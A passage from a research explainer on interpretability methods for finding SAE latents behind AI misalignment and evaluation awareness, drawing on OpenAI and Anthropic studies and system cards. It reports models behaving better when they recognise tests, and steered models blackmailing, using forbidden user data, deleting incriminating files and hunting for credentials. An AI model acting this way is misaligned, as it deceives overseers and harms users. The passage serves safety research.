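A negative gradient means that raising the latent lowers the loss and so makes the answer more probable. Latent Y is three times as far above its average as X, but the answer is 25 times less sensitive to Y, so Y's score is much lower. The answer is most sensitive to Z, but Z scores zero because it is at its average and so contributed nothing unusual to this answer.

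Ranking by the gradient alone would put Z first. Dupré la Tour and Mossing note that such a ranking is better for finding latents that could produce an answer, while attribution is better for finding those that did produce it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) provides some evidence for this distinction in image models. Latents chosen by sensitivity alone had slightly larger effects under weak steering, but their effects levelled off sooner and became less stable as steering got stronger.

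To concentrate on the behaviour, the OpenAI researchers take two answers that the model gave to the same prompt, one misaligned and one not, and subtract their attributions. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}^{\text{mis}} - \delta_{i,t}^{\text{ok}} = -\,\big((g_t^{\text{mis}} - g_t^{\text{ok}})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

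A latent for the topic of the question probably makes both answers more likely, so most of its score cancels out. The researchers average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs.

Like Arditi and Chen's cosine score, the formula ignores the SAE's encoder, so a latent can score well on tokens where it is not active. It also covers only the prompt, not the answer.

### When the estimate fails

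The straight-line approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's current value and its average. It fails, for example, on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose the probability of a misaligned answer is a sigmoid of latent Y's value and is currently 98%. The gradient of the loss is then −0.02 and the attribution is 0.12, as in the table. But lowering Y by 6 would reduce the probability to 11% and raise the loss by 2.20, about 18 times the estimate. A low score can therefore mean that the latent has little effect on later layers, or that it is so far up the curve that a slightly lower value would barely change the output. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points on the way to the baseline, but it takes more computation.

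The simple version often works well enough. Guo and colleagues tested it in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less probable 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs were right only 17% to 35% of the time, partly because the team counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. When the team steered by each latent's maximum activation, attribution identified the latent with the largest effect in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the activation-based statistic. At five times the maximum, most estimates were off by more than half. Attribution and strong steering can disagree because they measure effects at very different strengths.

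Estimating one latent's effect on other latents is harder, because a small change can switch them on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), when zeroing a latent in public TopK SAEs changed which latents were active, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change. OpenAI's score avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the model's answer without rerunning the SAE.

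A ranking by causal effect can also favour the wrong latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that latents with large ablation effects often just reconstruct one dominant component of the activations, and that retraining the SAE with another seed often gives different high-effect latents. Removing such a latent probably damages all of the model's answers. Subtracting one answer's attributions from another's should help, since damage that affects both equally cancels out.

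### Two case studies

Dupré la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, which had become broadly misaligned. They sampled its answers to get 35 pairs, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt, and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. The first latent promotes words such as "outrage", the second "murdering" and the fourth "fraudulent". For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activation was highest in the misaligned model relative to a separate aligned one.

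They then steered with every latent in both lists, subtracting it in the misaligned model and adding it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The attribution list contained more latents that reduced misalignment and more that produced it than the other list did, and its latents had a larger average effect in both directions.

The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers, the attribution list again contained more latents that steered the behaviour, in both directions, and its latents had a larger average effect.

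This result is expected, because attribution starts from examples of the behaviour, whereas the activation difference responds to anything that differs between the two models. Dupré la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, which changes many unrelated things. But the comparison covers only the top 100 latents in each ranking. A longer list, such as the 1,000 latents in OpenAI's original study, can partly make up for a weak ranking.

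### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other latent in either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, because the aligned model in the first case study showed no misalignment before steering.

The latent's top-activating examples give little hint of this. GPT-5 described them as "long-form political argumentation" about policy, government and ideological conflict. The logit lens gives a better hint, with words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". Answers steered with the latent were provocative and aggressive and often used violent or extreme language, so the researchers named the latent "provocative" after its effect rather than the text that activates it.

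An analyst looking for latents about villains, jailbreaks or toxic speech would probably have skipped one for political argument, yet similar latents appear in other models. The Gemma 2 latents for collective mobilisation and gender morality also concern heated public rhetoric, and the best latent for steering Llama in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* activates on propagandistic praise.

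It is less clear why one latent should cause both malice and excessive agreement. Perhaps both involve abandoning a measured tone, since an assistant that tells users they are utterly right is also exaggerating. If the undesirable answers in both sets of pairs were more emphatic than the acceptable ones, attribution would pick up a latent for emphasis. That latent could still cause the behaviour, but it would cause extreme answers in general, so "misaligned persona" would be the wrong name for it. Comparing pairs in which both answers are equally emphatic would help settle this.

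### Latents that fall

Fine-tuning also lowers the activation of some latents, which a list of rises leaves out. OpenAI's follow-up study examined the 1,000 latents that fell most after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. Several of them could restore aligned behaviour when their directions were added back to the misaligned models.

Most of the ten strongest latents relate to answering questions or giving advice. Two are active where an answer begins in question-and-answer text, and others are active on planning advice, lifestyle advice and supportive advice from peers. A few fit this pattern less well, such as one for sad news and another for quotations in official announcements.

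Latent #-1 had the strongest effect. Adding it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. Each of the other nine latents made the models less coherent. On web pages, #-1 is most active on instructional, explanatory text. In chats, it peaks on the token that marks the start of the assistant's answer, where it is more active than any other latent in the dictionary. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active for the assistant. Adding its direction produced clear, neutral and practical advice, and subtracting it produced whimsical, abstract answers. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

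This latent's name is better supported than most, because the evidence comes from web text, chat formatting, a comparison of roles, and steering. Other models have similar latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raising a Llama latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67% in the medical model, and raising a Gemma 2 latent for polite uncertainty reduced it from 27.50% to 1.25%.

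### Drivers and protectors

OpenAI found that the misaligned persona latents can both cause and reduce misalignment, while many of the best falling latents work in only one direction. Adding them to a misaligned model restores its alignment, but subtracting them from the original model causes little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive misalignment and that the falling latents protect against it.

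A simpler explanation is that steering can remove misalignment in many ways but can produce it only by moving the model towards something specific. Adding the assistant latent moves the model towards plain, practical advice, which would probably suppress almost any unusual behaviour, including harmless quirks. Subtracting it moves the model away from that style without determining what replaces it, and OpenAI's steered answers became whimsical, not malicious. The same asymmetry could therefore appear even if the drop in the latent's activation played no part in making the model misaligned.

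Redundancy could also produce it, if other latents maintain the assistant's usual behaviour when one is subtracted. Subtracting the whole group from the original model would test this.

Some results from other models also make this division less clear. In Gemma 3 27B, a latent for jailbreak personas made the control model misaligned 62% of the time, while one for science fiction about AI and space colonies did so only 4% of the time. But in the model trained on bad legal advice, subtracting the science-fiction latent reduced misalignment from 25% to 9%, while subtracting the jailbreak latent reduced it only to 16%. Both latents had risen in all three domains, so subtracting a latent that rose can reduce misalignment substantially even if that latent barely produces it.

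Some falling latents are exceptions too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu required every latent in their main set to work in both directions, and the set includes some that fell. Subtracting those made the original Llama somewhat misaligned.

Their training experiments support the broader claim that falls in latent activation contribute to misalignment. Blocking only the rises or only the falls prevented less misalignment than blocking both. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each partial test also blocked fewer latents, which the team separately found to be less effective.

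Alternatively, the model's characters may have become less distinct from one another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to represent different characters, as well as moving the assistant towards a darker one. If so, the assistant latent might fall as part of a general decline, and latents for unrelated, harmless characters should fall too.

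OpenAI's steering results don't show which explanation is right, because the steering strength was fixed regardless of how far each latent had fallen. Restoring latent #-1 only to its level in the original model would better test whether its fall is part of the cause.

### Combining the rankings

Attribution with an average baseline can show what contributed to an answer, but not what fine-tuning changed. A latent may contribute just as much in the original model. To explain a change in behaviour, a researcher can replace the baseline with the original model's activation on the same prompt:

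$$\delta_{i,t}^{\text{change}} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t^{\text{ft}} - a_t^{\text{orig}})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient in the fine-tuned model. This score multiplies the change by the sensitivity, and it works the same way for rises and falls. If a latent fell by 3 and the gradient along its direction is +0.4, so that a higher value would make the misaligned answer less probable, its score is −0.4 × −3 = 1.2. The score is subject to the errors of the straight-line approximation, so the top latents would still need steering tests.

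Ustaomeroglu and Qu select latents by the size of the change and then by steering, without using gradients. They take the 250 largest rises and the 250 largest falls, then steer with each latent in both models. A latent's score is the misalignment it adds to the original model plus the misalignment it removes from the misaligned one. They keep about 40 rising and 40 falling latents, tune the steering strength for each under the same 10% limit on incoherent answers that OpenAI used, and choose the best 20. Their method avoids the approximation but requires hundreds of steering tests, and it can still miss a latent outside the first 500. Adding the top few hundred latents by attribution to the first list would reduce that risk with little extra work.

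Attribution needs examples of the behaviour, ideally good and bad answers to the same prompts. Dupré la Tour and Mossing also recommend using answers the model itself produced, because the aim is to find what caused them. Thirty-five pairs were enough for emergent misalignment, where bad answers were common. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, collecting 35 bad ones would take about 35,000 samples.

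An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong still has to start by ranking latents by activation difference. If the top latents suggest a behaviour and targeted prompts then elicit it, the auditor can collect pairs of responses with and without the behaviour and use attribution to find latents that the first ranking placed too low.

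## What does the method show in a released model?

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one, latent by latent. The model's *System Card* (2025), which reports on its testing, calls this the first audit of its kind on a frontier language model, as far as Anthropic knows. Nobody had planted a fault in the model for the auditors to find. Its post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, was longer and broader than the fine-tuning in the studies of emergent misalignment.

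The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. As training progressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often that it was being tested. Models that make such remarks rarely do anything harmful in the same answer, so a test can make a model look safer than it would be in real use. Researchers can discard answers that mention a test, but that doesn't help if a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

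### Eight sets of text

The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ran it on an early post-training snapshot and on the final model, averaged each latent's activation over tokens, and ranked the latents by how much that average rose. Some latents have index numbers above a million, so the dictionary was large. A language model wrote most of the latents' labels, and the team wrote some by hand.

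They did this for several of eight sets of text, four of which tempt the model to misbehave. One of these four, the "synthetic honeypots", consists of computer-written scenarios in which the model works as an agent with tools and emails, and has a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. In one scenario, it could delete evidence that it had recommended suppliers who paid it. Anthropic had used very similar scenarios in training. The other three cover blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. Of the remaining four sets, one asks for the model's opinions and one tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The last two, random pre-training documents and generic chat questions, served largely as controls.

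These are the ten latents that rose most on three of the sets, with the labels shortened:

| Rank | Honeypots (prompts only) | Blackmail | Generic chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | Machine-generated text | Start of a user's question |
| 2 | Cautious or refusing AI language | Rationalism and AI safety | Colon that opens the user's turn |
| 3 | Word fragments | Formal text and chat layout | Pieces of technical terms |
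| 4 | Document formatting | Sexual role play | Another colon before the user's turn |
| 5 | Harmful how-to requests | Fake or suspicious content | First word of a user's message |
| 6 | Colons in JSON, a data format | Business email | First word after a turn marker |
| 7 | Polite closings | Fictional content | Marker of the assistant's turn |
| 8 | Prompt injection attempts | Enthusiastic writing | Boundaries between turns |
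| 9 | Machine-generated text | Personal storytelling in chats | Markers of a request |
| 10 | JavaScript and similar code | Personal stories with constraints | Question words |

The latent for fake content also ranked first on research sabotage and third on financial crimes. It is active on false statements and made-up terms and promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The latent for machine-generated text is active on boilerplate and nonsense and promotes "lorem", the start of a standard placeholder text. The latent for fictional content promotes "fictional". The fourth latent that interested the team is active on discussions of AI safety and on the website LessWrong, which hosts many of them.

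About half of the honeypot list has no obvious connection with misbehaviour, and the chat list is all formatting. An auditor who read only the labels would have had to pick out "fake or suspicious content" from among JSON colons and word fragments. In the controls, latents barely changed on pre-training documents, so a uniform drift across all text doesn't explain the rises on the honeypots, and none of the four latents made the top ten on generic chat questions.

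The team still chose these four latents partly for their meaning. They left out a latent labelled as sexual role play, though it appears in three of the four misbehaviour lists and ranks first on financial crimes. Tests of financial crime presumably contain nothing sexual, so this label, which a researcher wrote by hand, probably covers only part of what the latent responds to. The other labels could also be too narrow.

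Some latents also became less active on the misbehaviour tests. One is active when an AI speaks as a "mystical", often harmful character, and another is active on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. On the opinion questions, the latent whose activity fell most represents an AI reflecting on itself.

### Why the result on prompts matters most

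For the other misbehaviour tests, the team measured activations on the prompts and the model's replies together, so a latent for fake content could have risen only because the final model wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in every sampled research sabotage scenario, so the fact that the latent ranked first there is weak evidence about anything the model left unsaid.

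For the honeypots, the team measured only the prompts. Both snapshots received the same text, so in the earlier two-by-two comparison, the whole rise comes from the model. In the financial crimes scenarios, the latent for fake content still ranked third, even though the final model mentioned a test in only 10% of them.

However, measuring the prompts alone doesn't establish what the latent represents. The scenarios are staged, but they are also full of wrongdoing, such as hidden payments and falsified records. A latent that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" might have risen because the final model is better at detecting misconduct, a welcome change that would have little to do with recognising tests. This explanation is less plausible for the machine-generated text latent, since placeholder text has nothing to do with misconduct.

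Testing the latent on real emails about a real fraud, and on staged emails about a harmless office matter, could also help decide between these readings. If the latent represents staging, it should rise on the harmless staged emails and stay low on the real fraud. If it represents misconduct, the opposite should happen.

The team also used a method that doesn't involve latents, called logit diff amplification. At each token, it takes the scores that two models give to every possible next token and exaggerates the difference between them:

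$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, −1 gives the old one, and 1 doubles the difference. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, remarks about being tested became more frequent on the honeypots under amplification, and often came earlier in the answer. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began analysing a board meeting, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This favours the staging reading, because the amplified model commented on the scenario's purpose as well as the misconduct in it.

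### Suppressing the latents

The team next tested whether these latents affect behaviour by subtracting each of 14 directions from the model's activations at every token. Ten were latents, including the four above and others with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

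Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of 100 honeypot scenarios and took no misaligned actions. Steering with each of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to between 1% and 5% for many directions, reached 8% or 9% at most, and stayed at zero for others. Ten random latents, subtracted at the same strength as the chosen ones, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

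Eight or nine bad actions in 100 runs are hard to attribute to chance, because ten random latents produced none in 1,000 runs. A rate of 1% means little, though, because it is a single action. The comparison is also less fair for the directions from prompt pairs than for the latents, because the team didn't scale those directions to the same length, and a longer vector could cause more bad actions simply because it is longer.

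The effect depended heavily on the test. In 50 research sabotage scenarios, suppression led to misaligned actions in at most a few runs, or a few per cent, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In the financial crimes scenarios, suppression led to no misaligned actions. On the honeypots, the highest rate of misaligned actions under suppression was still below the roughly 11% for unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in other ways.

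The team then suppressed the same kinds of direction during longer audits, in which another AI plays out a scenario over many turns. Suppressing either of two directions, one of which was the latent for fake content, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than suppressing random latents did. In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the fake-content latent suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. This is only one transcript, but it counts against the misconduct reading, because the model still identified the violation while the latent was suppressed.

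Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting them to suppress the first also weakens the second. It considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. That is a good argument for the pairs, but it is weaker for a latent that promotes the word "fraud", since the word itself refers to bad conduct.

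Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files among its routine tasks without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. The team suggests that it may have started taking every available action. The unsteered answer to that scenario hadn't mentioned a test, so the example could also mean that the model had recognized the test without saying so, and that this had kept it from deleting the files.

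None of these tests returned a latent to its level in the early snapshot, so they don't show whether the rise itself helped prevent misaligned actions.

### Do the natural levels predict behaviour?

The team also looked for a connection without steering. They used the early snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few other answers remained. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and sorted the 1,000 answers into those that mentioned a test, those that were aligned without mentioning one, and those that were misaligned without mentioning one. They checked how well the activations of the four latents, separately and added together, distinguished these groups.

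The latents were modestly good at identifying answers that mentioned a test when measured over prompts and answers together, though this could be a reaction to the words of the answer. Among answers that didn't mention a test, they distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance. Both results were in the same direction but even weaker when measured on the prompts alone. Anthropic stresses that the latents account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

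This weak result casts little doubt on the steering evidence. All ten answers to a prompt share the same prompt activations, so those activations cannot explain why the model misbehaves in one run and not in another. The honeypots also resemble one another, so a latent for staging is probably fairly high on all of them. Mixing obviously staged scenarios with highly realistic ones would make a better test.

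Anthropic concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests became more prominent during training and influences some of its behaviour, even when the model doesn't mention it. Anthropic calls the rise of the fake-content latent "likely partially responsible" for the fall in misaligned behaviour on these tests. It doesn't understand the mechanism, and says that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison, which is mildly reassuring, although the team notes that its experiments can't rule out strategic deception. When suppression led to bad behaviour in the longer audits, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

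The evidence for this conclusion is good by the standards of the field. The latent's activation rises on fixed text, suppressing the latent changes the model's behaviour, random latents have less effect, and a method that doesn't use latents supports the same conclusion. The size of the effect is much less certain because the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand and it differed between experiments.

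### Storytelling in Claude Opus 4.5

Two months later, the same analysis gave a less clear result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 again compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. A latent labelled "Narrative storytelling prose" had the second-largest rise on the blackmail test and on a test called Framing for Crimes, and the eighth-largest on research sabotage. Various latents for harmful content fell on these tests. Anthropic says the significance of this is unclear and suggests that the model may increasingly regard the scenarios as low-stakes stories or role play.

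If so, this would be another form of the finding from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the falling latents fit that reading, since a model that treats blackmail as fiction might represent less real harm. But a latent for the names of generic or fictional characters had the sixth-largest fall on Framing for Crimes, and one for jailbreaks and role-play instructions had the sixth-largest fall on research sabotage. One might expect both to rise if the model had come to see the scenarios as fiction.

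There is a duller explanation. The scenarios are narratives, with characters, conflicts and a sequence of events, and post-training may have made the latent respond more strongly to narrative writing of any kind, true or invented. Or the final model may narrate its own actions more in its replies. Measuring only the prompts would rule out the effect of the replies, as it did for the honeypots. Further experiments could then separate the two remaining readings:

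| Experiment | If the model treats the scenarios as fiction | If the latent responds to narrative style |
|---|---|---|
| Run both snapshots on true accounts written as narrative | Little rise | A similar rise |
| Rewrite the test scenarios as terse records | The rise remains | The rise mostly disappears |
| Return the latent to its early level in the final model | The model acts differently or mentions tests less | At most, its writing style changes |

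The last experiment needs careful interpretation, because treating a scenario as fiction could change a model's behaviour in either direction. The model might behave well because it suspects a test, or play a harmful character because it believes nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic also tracked a hand-picked set of latents on transcripts from reinforcement learning and found that the latents for evaluation awareness or deception did not rise substantially. This result is little evidence about the storytelling latent, because the text was different. Anthropic had removed honeypot-like scenarios from this model's training, so the training transcripts should have contained few situations like those in the tests.

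The steering tests were less conclusive than before. The team chose latents by how well they separated transcripts in which a model was aware of being tested from those in which it wasn't, rather than by how much the latents had risen. Suppressing these latents in the longer audits modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random latents also increased it, though less, so part of the effect came from steering itself. Only suppressing the chosen latents increased blackmail, and the increase was slight. Neither intervention changed the results on research sabotage or Framing for Crimes.

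Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness influences Claude Opus 4.5 less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as its predecessor, so how often a model mentions a test is evidently a poor measure of how much its behaviour depends on recognising a test.

### The models of 2026

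Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) also compares snapshots, and this time the comparison raised no particular concerns. On the misbehaviour tests, latents for AIs in science fiction and for AIs explaining their own nature fell, which may mean that the model associates these scenarios with science fiction less than it did before. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on honesty tests, and latents for scepticism about the supernatural rose on sycophancy tests. Both increases match what the training was meant to achieve.

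A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content also rose across many kinds of test. Anthropic gives no explanation, and the model's behaviour doesn't suggest an obvious one. In the audits, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 for spiritual behaviour such as unprompted prayers and mantras. The two findings are compatible, because the audits compared two models, while the latent's rise was measured between two snapshots of one model. Still, a prediction of the model's behaviour based on the latent's label would probably have been wrong.

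For the suppression tests, the team stopped using SAE latents and used only directions from contrasting prompts. It built its random controls the same way, from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls match the tested directions better than those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where prompt-pair directions were compared with random latents. Only suppressing the direction that contrasts "testing" with "conversation" had a sizeable effect. It increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, while blackmail, sabotage and framing stayed near zero.

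Suppression may not remove a model's unspoken recognition of a test, which affects how to interpret all the suppression tests. The team looked for such recognition in the blackmail scenarios with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. Suppression almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the oracle still found signs of recognition in a fairly high share of runs. If something similar happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 8% or 9% would not measure how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real, and the true figure could be higher.

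The emphasis had shifted by April, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a much larger monitoring effort. The team started from a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, cheating on tasks and evaluation awareness, rather than from the latents that had risen most. It found latents for each concept, sampled transcripts throughout post-training, and flagged those on which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. This approach avoids lists full of latents that fire on JSON colons, and it gives reviewers specific transcripts to read. It can't find problems nobody thought to list, although the team did add latents that it noticed along the way.

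The team also tried to explain changes in behaviour by changes in latents, with little success. It took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and post-trained models continue them. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but was slightly less likely to deceive or act destructively. But the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, so the same rise could mean different things at different times. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how strongly a latent steered behaviour and how much its activation had shifted. Likewise, in the results for emergent misalignment in much smaller models, the size of a rise didn't predict how well a latent steered.

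In Claude Mythos Preview, a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Subtracting the latent made the model look for ordinary ways to do the task. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a little of such a latent encouraged the bad action, while adding a lot prevented it. Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the act and the fact that it is wrong. Testing the latent in only one direction and at one strength would have given a misleading account of what it does.

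The team again used descriptions of the model's activations to find out how often it silently recognised tests. In audits that didn't reveal they were tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some recognition, mostly unspoken. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, 7 of about 2,700 turns did (about 0.3%). The original finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 lacked this comparison with real use. The difference supports the idea that staged scenarios trigger such signals, but the comparison is imperfect because most of the coding sessions had lower stakes.

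Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) has no section on model diffing, but it includes a shorter check of how well two signals distinguish test transcripts from real ones. One signal comes from three directions built from contrasting prompts, and the other is the model's own estimate of how likely a transcript is to be a test. Both separate entirely invented scenarios from real sessions. For tests based on real sessions or run in a real coding environment, the result depends on which signal the team uses. The check needs few resources and measures evaluation awareness directly, but the team knew to measure it only because studying an earlier model's latents had helped show that it was worth measuring.

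## Why did training raise the latent, and would the behaviour appear without it?

Anthropic's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that suppressing a latent changed the model's behaviour. They did not show that training had improved the behaviour by raising that latent. Explanations of emergent misalignment have the same gap. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's misalignment from 0% to 40%, but it would have reached 38% even if the latent had never risen. The latent could still pass every steering test, because steering strongly along its direction makes the model malicious regardless of what training did.

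Evidence about training can show why the latent rose and whether the behaviour depends on the rise. If a higher activation makes the training answers more probable, that could explain why training raised the latent. If the latent rises before the behaviour appears, the behaviour didn't cause the rise. If the behaviour fails to appear when researchers hold the latent down during training, the model needed the rise to learn the behaviour, at least by the route it originally took.

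### Training pressure on the latent

Wang and colleagues tested whether raising the toxic persona latent alone would lower the training loss. They steered the original GPT-4o with the latent and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones.

A simplified case shows what this has to do with training. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and $d$ the latent's direction. Steering by a small amount $\alpha$ changes the loss by about $\alpha\, g \cdot d$. Now suppose the only trainable part of the model is a vector $b$ added to every activation at that layer. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $b$ by $-\eta g$, so its component along $d$ changes by

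$$\Delta b \cdot d = -\eta\, g \cdot d$$

This is positive exactly when a small amount of steering lowers the loss. Real fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, but the loss should push it in a similar direction.

The team also used the change in loss to predict whether a dataset contained bad advice. They scored the predictions by AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are bad) against recall (the share of bad cases flagged). The predictions scored 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 prompts. Random guessing would score the share of bad cases in the test, which is about 0.67 if the test covered all the advice datasets, with two bad versions for each good one. So the prediction is good, but less impressive than an AUROC of 0.91 would be, since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

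The rise in loss on good advice is also weak evidence. GPT-4o wrote those answers itself, so they were already probable, and almost any disturbance would make them less so. The fall in loss on bad advice is more informative. But for any direction with a non-zero slope, a small step one way or the other lowers the loss, so about half of all random directions would also produce a fall. To be strong evidence, the fall must be larger for this latent than for others, which could be checked by steering random latents at the same strength. The test establishes that raising the latent lowers the loss on bad advice, which could explain why training raised it, but it doesn't establish that the misalignment came about this way.

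### Which examples push hardest

The same slope can be calculated for a single training example. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, score each example $z$ by how much training on it would raise the activation along a chosen direction on a test prompt:

$$I_d(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(d \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $a$ is the activation. The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights, $H^{-1}$ corrects for the curvature of the loss, and the left-hand gradient converts the push into a change along $d$. With the minus sign, a positive score means a rise along $d$. Replacing $H$ and the terms linking the two inputs with the identity matrix reduces the score to $-d \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$, the slope from the loss test for one example.

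To check the scores, the team retrained Qwen2.5-7B on parts of four datasets, each half benign and half bad. They used a direction for "evil" instead of an SAE latent. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced how evil the model became, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could make it more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. But a purely bad subset should do more harm than a half-benign mixture, however researchers select it. The result therefore shows that the scores find harmful examples, but it is weaker evidence about whether training causes the harm through that direction.

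It is also unclear what makes an example harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differ between models. Influence correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive an answer was, but selecting data by those properties worked less well than selecting by influence.

### Does the latent rise first?

GPT-4o's toxic persona latent had risen when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. This is the best evidence on timing so far, but it comes from comparing separate training runs with different data. It shows that the latent responds to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score does, but doesn't show that the latent rises earlier within a run.

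The latent may also seem to rise before the behaviour only because it is easier to measure. Suppose the log-odds of a malicious answer start at −8 and increase in step with the latent. An increase of 2 raises the probability from 0.03% to 0.25%, which an evaluation with a few hundred answers would probably miss. An increase of 8 raises it to 50%. A better test would save copies of the model throughout one training run and track the latent alongside the probability of a fixed malicious answer, because that probability can show very small changes.

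Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model further on good data, and about 35 training steps removed nearly all the misalignment. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. After the health advice, the toxic persona latent had fallen but was still above its original level. A moderately raised latent can therefore coexist with almost no misalignment, either because the behaviour appears only when the latent passes a threshold or because it needs other changes too.

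### Holding the latents down during training

*BLOCK-EM* tests the explanation more directly than steering a finished model does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu intervened only during training and then evaluated the model without steering it, so their result is evidence about how the model came to misbehave. Steering a finished model can suppress misalignment that arose in some other way, as adding the assistant latent seems to do.

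They took the 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that their steering tests had selected. They then repeated the harmful fine-tuning while a frozen copy of the original model read the same text, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{i \in K^+} \max\big(0,\, f_i(x_t^{\text{ft}}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{orig}})\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \max\big(0,\, f_i(x_t^{\text{orig}}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{ft}})\big)^2\Big]$$

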